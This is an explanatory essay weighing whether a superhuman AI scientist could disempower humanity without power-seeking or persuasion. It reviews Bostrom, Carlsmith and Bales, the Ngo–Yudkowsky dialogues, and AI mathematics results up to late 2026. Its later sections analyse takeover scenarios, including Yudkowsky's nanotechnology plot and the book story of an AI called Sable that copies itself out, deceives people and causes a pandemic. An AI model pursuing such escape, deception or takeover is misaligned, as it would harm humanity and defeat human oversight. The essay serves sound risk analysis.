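# Could an AI Disempower Humanity Through Science Alone, or Would It Also Need to Seek Power and Persuade People?

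## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already help people do science, and some researchers argue that a system far better at it than any human could take control of the future from humans. They reason that scientific knowledge would lead to new technology, and that technology would give the system power. Critics answer that knowledge alone does not give a system power, because it would also have to want control, plan for it against people who resist, and get at least some of them to cooperate. The two sides disagree partly about what AI systems can do and partly about words, because "science", "power" and "control" each have several meanings.

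Suppose a company builds an AI system that outdoes every human scientist. It proves theorems, comes up with new hypotheses, designs the experiments that decide between them and turns the results into working machines. But it is hopeless with people. It bluffs badly, misreads negotiators and cannot write a persuasive letter. It also controls nothing, works on the problems the staff give it and runs on computers they can switch off. What would someone have to add before it could take control of the world?

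To disempower humanity, a system that so far only answers questions would first need a motive. It would have to be an *agent*, meaning a system that chooses actions in order to bring about outcomes. It would probably also need some *strategic ability*, which is skill at choosing actions over time against others who respond. This differs from *scientific ability*, which is skill at finding out how the world works and designing technology from it, through mathematics, hypotheses, experiments and engineering. Strategy has to allow for a government changing its plans when it learns of someone else's, whereas a metal's melting point stays the same whatever anyone plans.

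The system might also need *persuasion*, which is changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by misleading people or bypassing their judgement. If the system could do neither, it might make up for the lack of human helpers through *coordination*, in which several AI systems, or copies of one, act together toward a common end. People disagree about whether it would need all of these abilities.

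### Two lists of abilities that bring power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early answer in *Superintelligence* (2014) by naming six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains what the AI would use each one for. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) gave a shorter list of tasks that bring significant power to whoever performs them at an advanced level. The two lists overlap heavily.

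| Bostrom's superpower | What an AI could use it for | Nearest entry in Carlsmith's list |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | None |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Business, military and political strategy |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do | Social persuasion and manipulation |
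| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Hacking |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Scientific research; engineering |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover | None |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The imaginary scientist has a good claim to the technology research superpower, and perhaps to intelligence amplification, since designing better AI is a kind of research, but it plainly lacks social manipulation. Even in research, a machine that outperforms each individual scientist may still fall short of all of them working together. Carlsmith requires only that a system outperform the best humans on some set of these tasks, and he warns that this is not the same as outperforming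 the best human organisations equipped with the best technology, including AI systems that remain on their side.

Neither author assumes that an AI would gain these abilities together. Bostrom allowed that an AI's skills might be very uneven, and that it might use one skill to gain others. For example, an AI strong at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked.

An older objection is that greater intelligence may not bring greater power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objected that brains had grown a great deal before humans appeared without any comparable gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's advantage over people to a man's over a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's. Carlsmith, who is more worried than Davis, concedes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but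 never controlled the fate of mice. These comparisons are evidence against treating intelligence as a single quantity that turns into power at a fixed rate. They are weaker evidence against an argument that names a particular ability and explains what it would be used for, which is why the lists are useful.

### Being able to and trying to

*Power-seeking* means acquiring money, computing power, access or influence because they serve other aims. The table leaves it out because it is a disposition, something a system tends to do whether or not it does it well, and the table covers only abilities. A locksmith, for example, has the ability to open your front door but no inclination to do so. A system that lacks an ability tries and fails, while one that lacks the disposition doesn't try. The list "science, strategy, persuasion and power-seeking" therefore mixes abilities with a disposition.

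Careful versions of the argument separate whether AI could disempower humanity from whether it would try. Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* has one premise that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, and another that such AI will try. Carlsmith gives each of his six premises its own probability. He estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and in May 2022 raised the figure to above 10 per cent.

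Arguments usually connect the ability to the disposition through *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that many different goals give an agent reason to acquire power and avoid being switched off. For example, money helps with most projects, so agents pursuing those projects have some reason to want it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting worry the Problem of Power-Seeking.

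Carlsmith adds two conditions that a brilliant AI scientist might not meet. One is agentic planning, which means that the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. This is broader than the definition of an agent above, since a system that can only answer questions still qualifies if it chooses its answers to further an objective. The other is strategic awareness, which means that the system's model of the world is broad enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, plans ahead but has no strategic awareness because it models only the game.

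Even a system with the abilities and the disposition might not succeed. Carlsmith calls the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", since the outcome also depends on the opposition. A system capable of disempowering humanity in a world with weak defences could therefore be incapable of it in one where people have good monitoring and good AI of their own.

### Disempowerment, takeover and extinction

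*Disempowerment* means humanity as a whole lastingly loses the ability to decide its own future, whether or not anyone dies. *Takeover* means AI systems seize control against human wishes. *Extinction* means no humans are left.

Takeover is one of several routes to disempowerment. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) mentions that humanity could also be disempowered without anyone seizing power, if people put AI to so many uses that the world becomes too complex for them to understand or meaningfully shape. He also mentions that a small group of people could use AI to seize power for themselves. That would disempower everyone else and could be horrific, but it falls outside the definition used here because some humans would still be deciding humanity's future.

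A takeover also doesn't require a single ruling AI. One system acting alone would presumably need what Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. But Carlsmith points out that many systems, competing and cooperating with each other, could disempower humans without any one of them being in charge. Humans dominate chimpanzees in this way, although no single human rules the world.

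Extinction is an extreme case of disempowerment, and Dung uses it as his example. But extinction might not disempower humanity entirely, because, as Bales notes, people could leave behind a plan for AI systems to carry out after they were gone. Humans could also be disempowered and survive for a long time. Bales thinks disempowerment would still make extinction more likely, because many decisions would no longer rest with people who care whether humanity continues.

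### Why AI gaining power is not yet humans losing it

Bales's paper is about why humans would not necessarily become weaker if the imaginary scientist became powerful.

He distinguishes two meanings of power. *Power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and *power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Illegitimate power-over always has a loser, the party being dominated, but power-to need not. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different goals have reason to want the means of achieving them, is about power-to. Someone who infers that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it, on the grounds that power always comes at someone's expense, has switched from the second meaning to the first.

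The point applies especially to science, because the power a superhuman scientist would most naturally produce is the kind that others can share, such as the cancer cure.

Bales then looks for arguments that do succeed and finds two. In one, AI systems seek power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. This argument requires the systems' capabilities to fall in what he calls the "Goldilocks zone", neither too weak nor too strong. A weak system can't control people, and an extremely strong one has little to gain from their labour and little to fear from their interference. The argument is also easiest to defend if force serves the system better than trade, which is far from obvious, since people would fight back and might have AI allies.

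The other argument applies even if the system has no interest in people. While gathering resources, it could take what humans depend on or change the world in ways that leave them worse off. The argument depends almost entirely on whether the system's goals are what Bales calls "broadly-scoped", meaning that they cover long periods and large scales. A trading program that has to advise on one share within the next minute needs few resources, but one whose goal is to make money without limit could always use more.

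What people would lose also varies. Bales separates *domination*, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans; *incapacitation*, where people can no longer build decent lives; and *disenfranchisement*, where humans have no influence over how civilisation develops. One can occur without the others. He imagines humanity flourishing on Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy, leaving people with no say in events on the largest scale. Disenfranchisement is the closest to disempowerment as defined above, although Bales leaves it partly open whether the galaxy case counts.

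He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems are radically more capable than people and pursue unbounded goals, and notably weaker otherwise. He considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. The paper mostly assumes that AI systems will gain power, so it doesn't estimate how likely a takeover is. It does show that an argument for disempowerment has to establish more than that the AI would be very powerful.

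### What "alone" and "also need" mean

A condition is *sufficient* for a result if the result follows whenever the condition holds, and *necessary* if the result cannot happen without it. A key is sufficient to open a locked door, but it isn't necessary, because an axe would also work. The key is sufficient only under certain conditions, because it won't help if someone has bolted the door from the inside.

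The question asks both whether scientific ability is sufficient for an AI to disempower humanity and whether persuasion is necessary. These require different evidence. One workable route without persuasion would show that persuasion is unnecessary, but not that science is enough, because the route might depend on hacking or money. Showing that one scenario fails without human helpers doesn't show that every scenario does. Anyone who claims that science suffices also has to specify which defences they assume are in place, how much industry is automated, and how much access people have already given the system.

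Carlsmith doubts that any level of capability is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of danger, and writes that he has yet to hear of one. He deliberately set his own threshold low, so it includes some systems that would not be very threatening.

### Three claims inside "science is sufficient"

People who say superhuman science would be enough for an AI to disempower humanity can mean any of three things. Each needs its own test, given below.

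The *technology claim* is that an AI that wants power could take it with technology alone, without outwitting or winning over anybody. In the imaginary case, the scientist would now want control but be as tactless as before. One difficulty, as Carlsmith observes, is that research and manufacturing can require infrastructure large enough for people to notice.

The *package claim* is that an AI good enough at science would also have the other abilities, because the same underlying skills produce all of them. If so, nobody is likely to build the imaginary scientist. Scientific ability would be a sign that the system could also plan and persuade, and the system might use those abilities to take over without using science at all. Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, debated a version of this claim in 2021.

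The *by-product claim* is that an AI's science would disempower people even if the AI sought no power. By definition this would not be a takeover. Someone can hold this claim while rejecting the other two, and evidence that AI systems lack any drive for power would not refute it. Carlsmith is sceptical that catastrophe would happen this way. The harm a system can do without seeking power is more easily limited by the power it already has, and such a system won't fight to keep that power when people try to stop it, so he finds it much harder to see why they would fail to notice the problem and correct it. His reply is good as long as people can still tell what is going wrong and act on it, but they would have lost that ability in the over-complex world that Bales mentions.

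## What scientific ability consists of, and how much of it AI systems have

All three claims start from an AI that is much better than people at science. But science involves several activities, and a system can be very good at one and useless at another. These activities also differ in how much contact they need with the world outside the computer. The table lists six steps, from least contact to most, using the example of a team that wants to build a better battery.

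| Step | In the battery project | What shows whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Deriving how particles must move through an idealised crystal | A logical check, which a computer can do |
| Finding patterns in data already collected | Predicting which known materials will conduct well | Measurements that the system has not seen |
| Forming hypotheses | Suggesting why one family of materials wears out | Whether later observations fit |
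| Designing experiments | Choosing two samples that will age differently only if the suggestion is right | Whether the result can tell rival explanations apart |
| Running experiments | Making the samples and noticing that one is contaminated | Whether other laboratories get the same result |
| Engineering a product | Designing a battery that a factory can make by the million | Whether it works in use, at a price people will pay |

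Real projects go back and forth between these steps. Their order in the table matters because success near the top is a poor guide to success near the bottom. Unlike mathematics, which can be done with a pencil, making a battery requires materials, equipment and, so far, other people.

By late 2026, AI systems were extremely strong at proving theorems and, in some fields, at finding patterns in data. They could also do a lot of experimental work when the experiment was a computer program. The evidence on whether they form good hypotheses is mixed, and there is little evidence that they can run a physical laboratory or develop a physical product without people. The main figures on everyday research work come from the companies that build the systems.

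### Why science takes more than theorem-proving

In a 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky said his view of intelligence didn't rule out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He thought an AI might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns from other proofs and searching very deeply through combinations of them. Such a system wouldn't need to understand mathematics as deeply as people do. He was considerably more worried about AI doing science.

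Ngo guessed that the reason was that people have to judge the results. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but a scientific explanation has to make sense to somebody. Yudkowsky agreed and added that scientific hypotheses are about the real world, so a system that generates them has to model the world, which a theorem-prover doesn't need to do. His last reason was that scientists often have to plan experiments, which he described as searching for a setup whose results will differ depending on which hypothesis is true. The scientist also has to consider how valuable each possible result would be to know.

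Ngo replied that modelling the real world is "a very continuous variable", ranging from physics equations that are barely separable from mathematics to people running around in physical bodies. Results from a particle collider are a kind of sensory experience, but very different from the video and sound one receives while steering a body. He thought acting on the world was also a matter of degree, since good science seems to need much less of it than running a company does. He imagined an AI that could do experiments lasting a few hours or days and was very good at understanding the data, but that lost track of what it was doing after a week or a month because nobody had trained it on longer tasks.

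Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He said an AI that only analyses observations it didn't help produce would be more dangerous than a pure mathematician but maybe less dangerous than an active scientist. He didn't think the amount of contact was what mattered, though. Making a single dose of an mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would be almost as hard as making millions, because the main difficulty is being able to make any at all.

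The two points are compatible. Some steps have a high barrier to entry, as the vaccine example illustrates, but others, such as reading a data file, seem not to. Whether a system that plans experiments will also be good at planning other things is a separate question, discussed in the section on whether skill at science brings the other abilities.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is probably the best example of a great scientific result from a system with very little contact with the world. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists had spent decades working out these shapes in the laboratory, and a single protein often took months or years. AlphaFold learned from the shapes they found to predict a protein's shape from its chain alone.

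In 2020 AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, entered a blind contest. Competitors received the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had recently determined but not yet made public. For most of the proteins, AlphaFold's predictions came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. DeepMind later published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, a biochemist who designs new proteins.

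AlphaFold's predictions gave biologists power, of the shareable kind that Bales calls power-to, but gave AlphaFold none. AlphaFold takes in a chain of amino acids and returns the protein's shape. It doesn't choose which protein to look at next, it has no model of the people who read its predictions, and it has no aim that a false prediction would serve.

So a discovery doesn't automatically make the discoverer powerful. But AlphaFold is only weak evidence that scientific ability in general is harmless, because it did just one of the six steps. People posed the problem, collected the data over half a century and decided what to do with the answers. The imaginary scientist of the last section would do all that itself. AlphaFold is good evidence for Ngo's view that a system can go a long way in science with little contact with the world, but it doesn't show what happens when that contact increases.

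### Mathematics

In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, with 50 problems. The best score then was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it is now so easy that it can't distinguish between the best systems.

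The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) introduced a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The errors probably lowered the early scores a little, but they can't explain a rise of more than 90 percentage points.

Benchmark problems have known answers, but when a system claims to have proved something new, an expert usually has to read the proof. For First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, leading mathematicians supplied ten problems from their own specialities, at least a couple of which had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company considered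 at least five of the attempts likely to be correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. It had also been confident about one that turned out to be wrong. Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose therefore also require the human judgement that Yudkowsky associated with science.

By the summer, OpenAI was announcing results on unsolved problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists results that OpenAI says each resolve a long-standing problem or make substantial progress on one. Mathematicians disagreed about how original this kind of work was. Scientific American reported that one result from Astra was less novel than it had first appeared, because the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called it "creative and at the same time elementary". The magazine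 credited the model with superhuman patience in assembling pieces from the literature but saw no profound leap of thought. Such a model is quite close to the theorem-prover that Yudkowsky imagined in 2021, although such patience would be useful in most sciences.

#### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, claiming progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid service. OpenAI said nearly all the results came from a single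 AI agent with a single instruction, although some needed several attempts, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*.

OpenAI chose what to publish and outsiders can't see what it left out, so dividing 372 by 4,000, which gives about 9 per cent, doesn't produce a success rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. His comments appear in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

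Many of the results remain unverified. About 42 per cent of the main ones come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that results without a Lean version may contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day, after finding a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

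Three withdrawals out of 722 is very few, but that only counts errors someone has found, and experts need a long time to read hundreds of papers. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable and some to have errors, possibly serious ones. The writing also makes the papers harder to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some of the texts were AI slop, and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

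A proof can be useful before anyone understands it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had helped him avoid some technical difficulties in his own work. As of late November the proof had not passed review, and Kim didn't know whether anybody understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report.

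#### Proofs that a computer has checked

A Lean check removes most of the doubt about whether the reasoning is valid, but someone still has to make sure the code proves the right thing. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid motion always behave well. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, and writing and checking the formal version took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

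The best-verified result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had worked on with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their subject. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code.

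The people who maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers in different programming languages also accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that these checkers worked on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

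It's harder to say how much of the proof was Claude's. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. He says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says it "far outpaced me" near the end. But he admits that he isn't yet an expert in those parts and that his account of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. A machine-written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he published only the code.

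Even a sceptic should now accept that AI systems can contribute decisively to mathematics at the highest level. But this doesn't settle the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky, because both allowed for it. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that proves a famous conjecture in machine-readable form without having to explain it to anyone, and he thought a fairly shallow system might manage this. The Riemann proof is a much more impressive example of the same thing.

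A great theorem also may not give anyone power over the physical world. In October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of modern physics, exists in the mathematical sense. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders can't judge it yet. Many physicists don't much care about the question, because the theory already makes predictions that fit the data. On the same day OpenAI announced a result that could matter more, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain problems will always take computers a very long time to solve. If the disproof holds, some of these problems may be easier than people thought, but someone would still have to find fast methods for the tasks that matter in practice.

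### Choosing questions and forming hypotheses

A mathematician working on a famous conjecture already knows what would count as an answer. Most scientists have to decide which questions are worth asking and then think of explanations to test, and the evidence that AI systems can do this is weaker.

Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in the October manuscripts were so specific, or went so much against what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, AI systems can already find their own research questions in mathematics, where a system can test an idea entirely on a computer.

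In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). Enzymes are molecules, mostly proteins, that speed up chemical reactions in living things. A group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, Claude might still have supplied an important idea, or it might mostly have connected things that people had told it. That would be useful, but closer to finding patterns in existing data than to forming a new hypothesis about nature. The dispute is a good reason not to treat the announcement as a clear case of an AI making a biological discovery.

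In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how to tell real science from a good imitation. Yudkowsky said that people already produce large numbers of scientific-sounding papers that add up to very little progress, so an AI that wrote such papers would not necessarily be doing science. He wanted to know whether it could make good points that no professor had made before. Ngo thought that this would be very hard to verify, and he wasn't sure that most professors could make such points either. He also pointed out that, because Yudkowsky had a low opinion of peer review, good reviews of an AI's papers wouldn't count against Yudkowsky's view, which made it difficult to find a test on which the two would predict different results.

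One way around this is to have an AI's work judged by researchers who have studied the same question themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished projects for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original projects assessed the results and rejected both. When the team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

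This is some of the most relevant evidence available, because it separates carrying out research from producing a result that experts accept. But the study covers only two cases, which can't establish a failure rate, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach to the problem. OpenAI has since released a stronger model. Still, the outcome should make people cautious about inferring from FrontierMath that AI systems are superhuman researchers in general.

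### Research under direction, and work outside the computer

AI systems do better when a person decides what to work on. OpenAI, where people still set the research priorities, said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

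OpenAI made this assessment using its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene. The system could still be extremely useful, as human interns need help too. But the claim is about a productive assistant, and a company can gain a lot from thousands of assistants without having one system that could run the laboratory. The section on planning covers how long AI systems can work before they lose track.

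Designing and running experiments are near the bottom of the table, yet agents did a lot of this work in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues and in the research described in OpenAI's claim. This is probably because AI experiments run on computers, so an agent can write an experiment as code, start it and read the result. A chemist has to deal with dirty glassware, late deliveries and an instrument that drifts when the room warms up, and she often notices these problems because she is in the laboratory.

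None of the AI systems in these studies ran a physical laboratory or took a physical product from an idea to a factory. Researchers have tested whether AI advice helps novices with laboratory work, but the one randomised trial used models from mid-2025, and people still did the work by hand. AI systems can control robots and automated instruments, which may narrow the gap. For now, the claim that AI is superhuman at science as a whole relies heavily on evidence from mathematics and software.

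But software includes AI itself, so a system attempting what Bostrom called intelligence amplification would need a lot of computing power but no chemistry laboratory. People currently own the computers and decide what runs on them.

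## The argument that technology alone would be enough

Suppose AI systems come to master the parts of science they are still poor at, including work in physical laboratories. If the technology claim is right, one of them could then take over the world using only what it invented. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI far better than people at science could design technology that decides conflicts.
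2. It could get that technology built with little human help.
3. People could not respond in time.
4. The AI wants control.

The conclusion follows only if all four are true of the same AI, or of several acting together. I will assume for now that the AI wants control. Most of the remaining disagreement is about building the technology, which means turning a design on a computer into a physical object.

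People in the AI industry now make claims close to the first premise. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned of systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that AI could soon vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he expects coming models to speed up research in biology, weapons and economics.

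Neither man argued that science would be enough by itself, and Coxon also listed hacking and resources. A field can get a new theory overnight, but the word "overnight" leaves out the time it takes to build a new factory.

### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario

The best-known version of the argument is a scenario Yudkowsky sketched in 2022 involving nanotechnology, meaning machines on the scale of molecules. He claimed that a sufficiently intelligent system with even a modest connection to the outside world could build up its power until it no longer depended on human industry. In his example, the AI designs a microscopic factory, orders the materials over the internet and gets somebody to assemble them. The factory then makes better machines, which multiply, spread unseen and kill everyone at the same moment.

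The table shows what the AI would need from people at each stage.

| Stage | What the AI needs from people |
|---|---|
| Designing the first machine | Whoever owns its computers has to keep running it without realising what it is working on |
| Reaching the internet | Someone has to give it access or fail to keep it out |
| Ordering materials | Suppliers have to take its money and see nothing suspicious in the order |
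| Putting the materials together | Someone has to accept a bribe or believe a story, without knowing that an AI is behind it |
| Building better machines and spreading them | Nobody has to help, but nobody can be allowed to notice |
| Attacking | Nothing |

The scenario involves only a few people, and they do very little, which is a good reason to doubt that an AI would need charisma or a mass following to take over. Even the tactless scientist of the first section could probably place an order and pay for an errand, since people do both online every day with hardly any conversation. But the AI would also need money, a way to pay and an explanation that holds up if a supplier asks questions, and it would have to keep the project secret until it was finished. At most, the scenario shows that an AI with superhuman scientific ability might need only a little of everything else, which falls short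 of showing that science is enough.

Yudkowsky's own examples of dangerous systems fit this reading. One is an AI that can build nanotechnology and has people's permission to do so. Another can also build it, but has to get onto the internet without permission and pay a human to assemble the parts. A third hacks enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and a fourth understands people well enough to treat them as machinery. Only the first can rely on science alone, because people have already given it everything else it needs.

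He presented the nanotechnology story as the least he thinks a *superintelligence*, an AI far more intelligent than humans, could manage. He would expect a real one to find something better, so a chemist who proved that the tiny factory couldn't work would not refute his general claim. But this also makes the claim hard to test, and nobody knows how much human help an unknown method would take.

In 2025 Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The book tells a longer story, about an imaginary AI called Sable, in which people matter much more. Sable copies itself out of the company that made it, gets money and works through people, many of whom don't know who they are working for. It causes a pandemic, and the survivors then give AI more computing power and more robots because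 they need help treating the sick and replacing lost workers. Technology that makes people unnecessary is developed only after this.

The authors offer this story as one illustration of how things might go and don't claim to predict the details. It is more believable than the 2022 version in one respect, since Sable doesn't have to get an exotic machine to work before it has any power. But for the same reason, it is a weaker example of science alone being enough. Sable deceives people from early on, and much of its power comes from their dependence on it.

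### Would better science decide a conflict?

The first premise combines the claim that a more intelligent scientist would make discoveries much faster with the claim that the resulting technology would determine who is in control.

Sceptics about the speed of discovery point out that the number of scientific articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, yet science doesn't obviously progress much faster than it did. If so many more researchers have made so little difference, a lack of something else, such as good data or instruments, may be limiting progress. Scientists also often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that people can't make a discovery until the groundwork is there, however clever they are.

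One reply is that AI scientists would think and share ideas much faster than humans, so the groundwork would also build up faster. Another is that producing a hundred times as many papers is not the same as being a hundred times better as a scientist. I don't know of any historical case that would settle this, because nobody has ever observed such a scientist.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related objection in an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander in autumn 2026, arguing that an intelligent system can know only so much about the world without observing it and experimenting on it. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop just short of the human level.

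That is a strong reply to anyone who doubts that AI will outthink people, as Pinker had for several years. But Pinker could concede it and still say that a brilliant AI has to wait for experimental results. AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. It could learn this way because the rules of Go determine who has won. Mathematics is similar, since a computer can check a formal proof. But an AI can't learn how an unfamiliar material behaves by playing against itself.

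History gives mixed support to the first premise, that superior technology brings control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. It later failed to achieve its goals in Vietnam and Afghanistan against opponents with far worse equipment. But in both wars it wanted a friendly government that local people would accept, and it used less force than it could have. An AI that didn't care how many people died, and wanted nothing from the survivors, would be less constrained in these ways. So the premise is more plausible for an AI that wants to get rid of people than for one that wants them to work for it.

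### Getting the technology built

Turning a design into a working technology takes precise equipment, the right raw materials, repeated tests and know-how from similar work. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from the first designs to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. A computer chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. An AI planning a takeover would also risk exposure if a test failed.

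These examples probably exaggerate the difficulty. Much of the time in a military project goes on budgets, contracts and changes of mind, which would delay an AI working for itself less. A machine that copies itself would also make a large factory unnecessary. As in Yudkowsky's example of the sixteenth-century vaccine, the hard part is making the first one. But such a plan depends heavily on the first machine working, and the AI would have to build it with whatever equipment it could reach.

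Critics of the nanotechnology scenario used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out the shapes of proteins, and AlphaFold has since done it. That should make people slower to claim that some knowledge can come only from a laboratory. However, AlphaFold was trained on shapes that biologists had already measured, and no such data exist for machines that nobody has built. An AI could try to calculate their behaviour from the laws of physics, but exact calculations for large molecules take far too much computing power, so it would have to use approximations and check some of them against real experiments.

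Robots could do some of the physical work. RAND, an American research institute, has warned that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from giving hostile AI systems bodies. An AI that took over robots wouldn't have to persuade anyone to lift or carry things, although it would need to be good at hacking. RAND adds that existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. A robot that moves boxes in a warehouse may not be able to repair a delicate instrument.

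Automated laboratories come closest to replacing the paid helper in Yudkowsky's story. Some companies already run experiments that customers order over the internet, with robots doing much of the routine handling. Staff still stock the shelves, repair the machines and decide which customers to accept. An AI that used such a laboratory would no longer have to bribe an assistant, but it would have to get the company to accept its order. As of late 2026, people still did most of the work of turning a design into a product.

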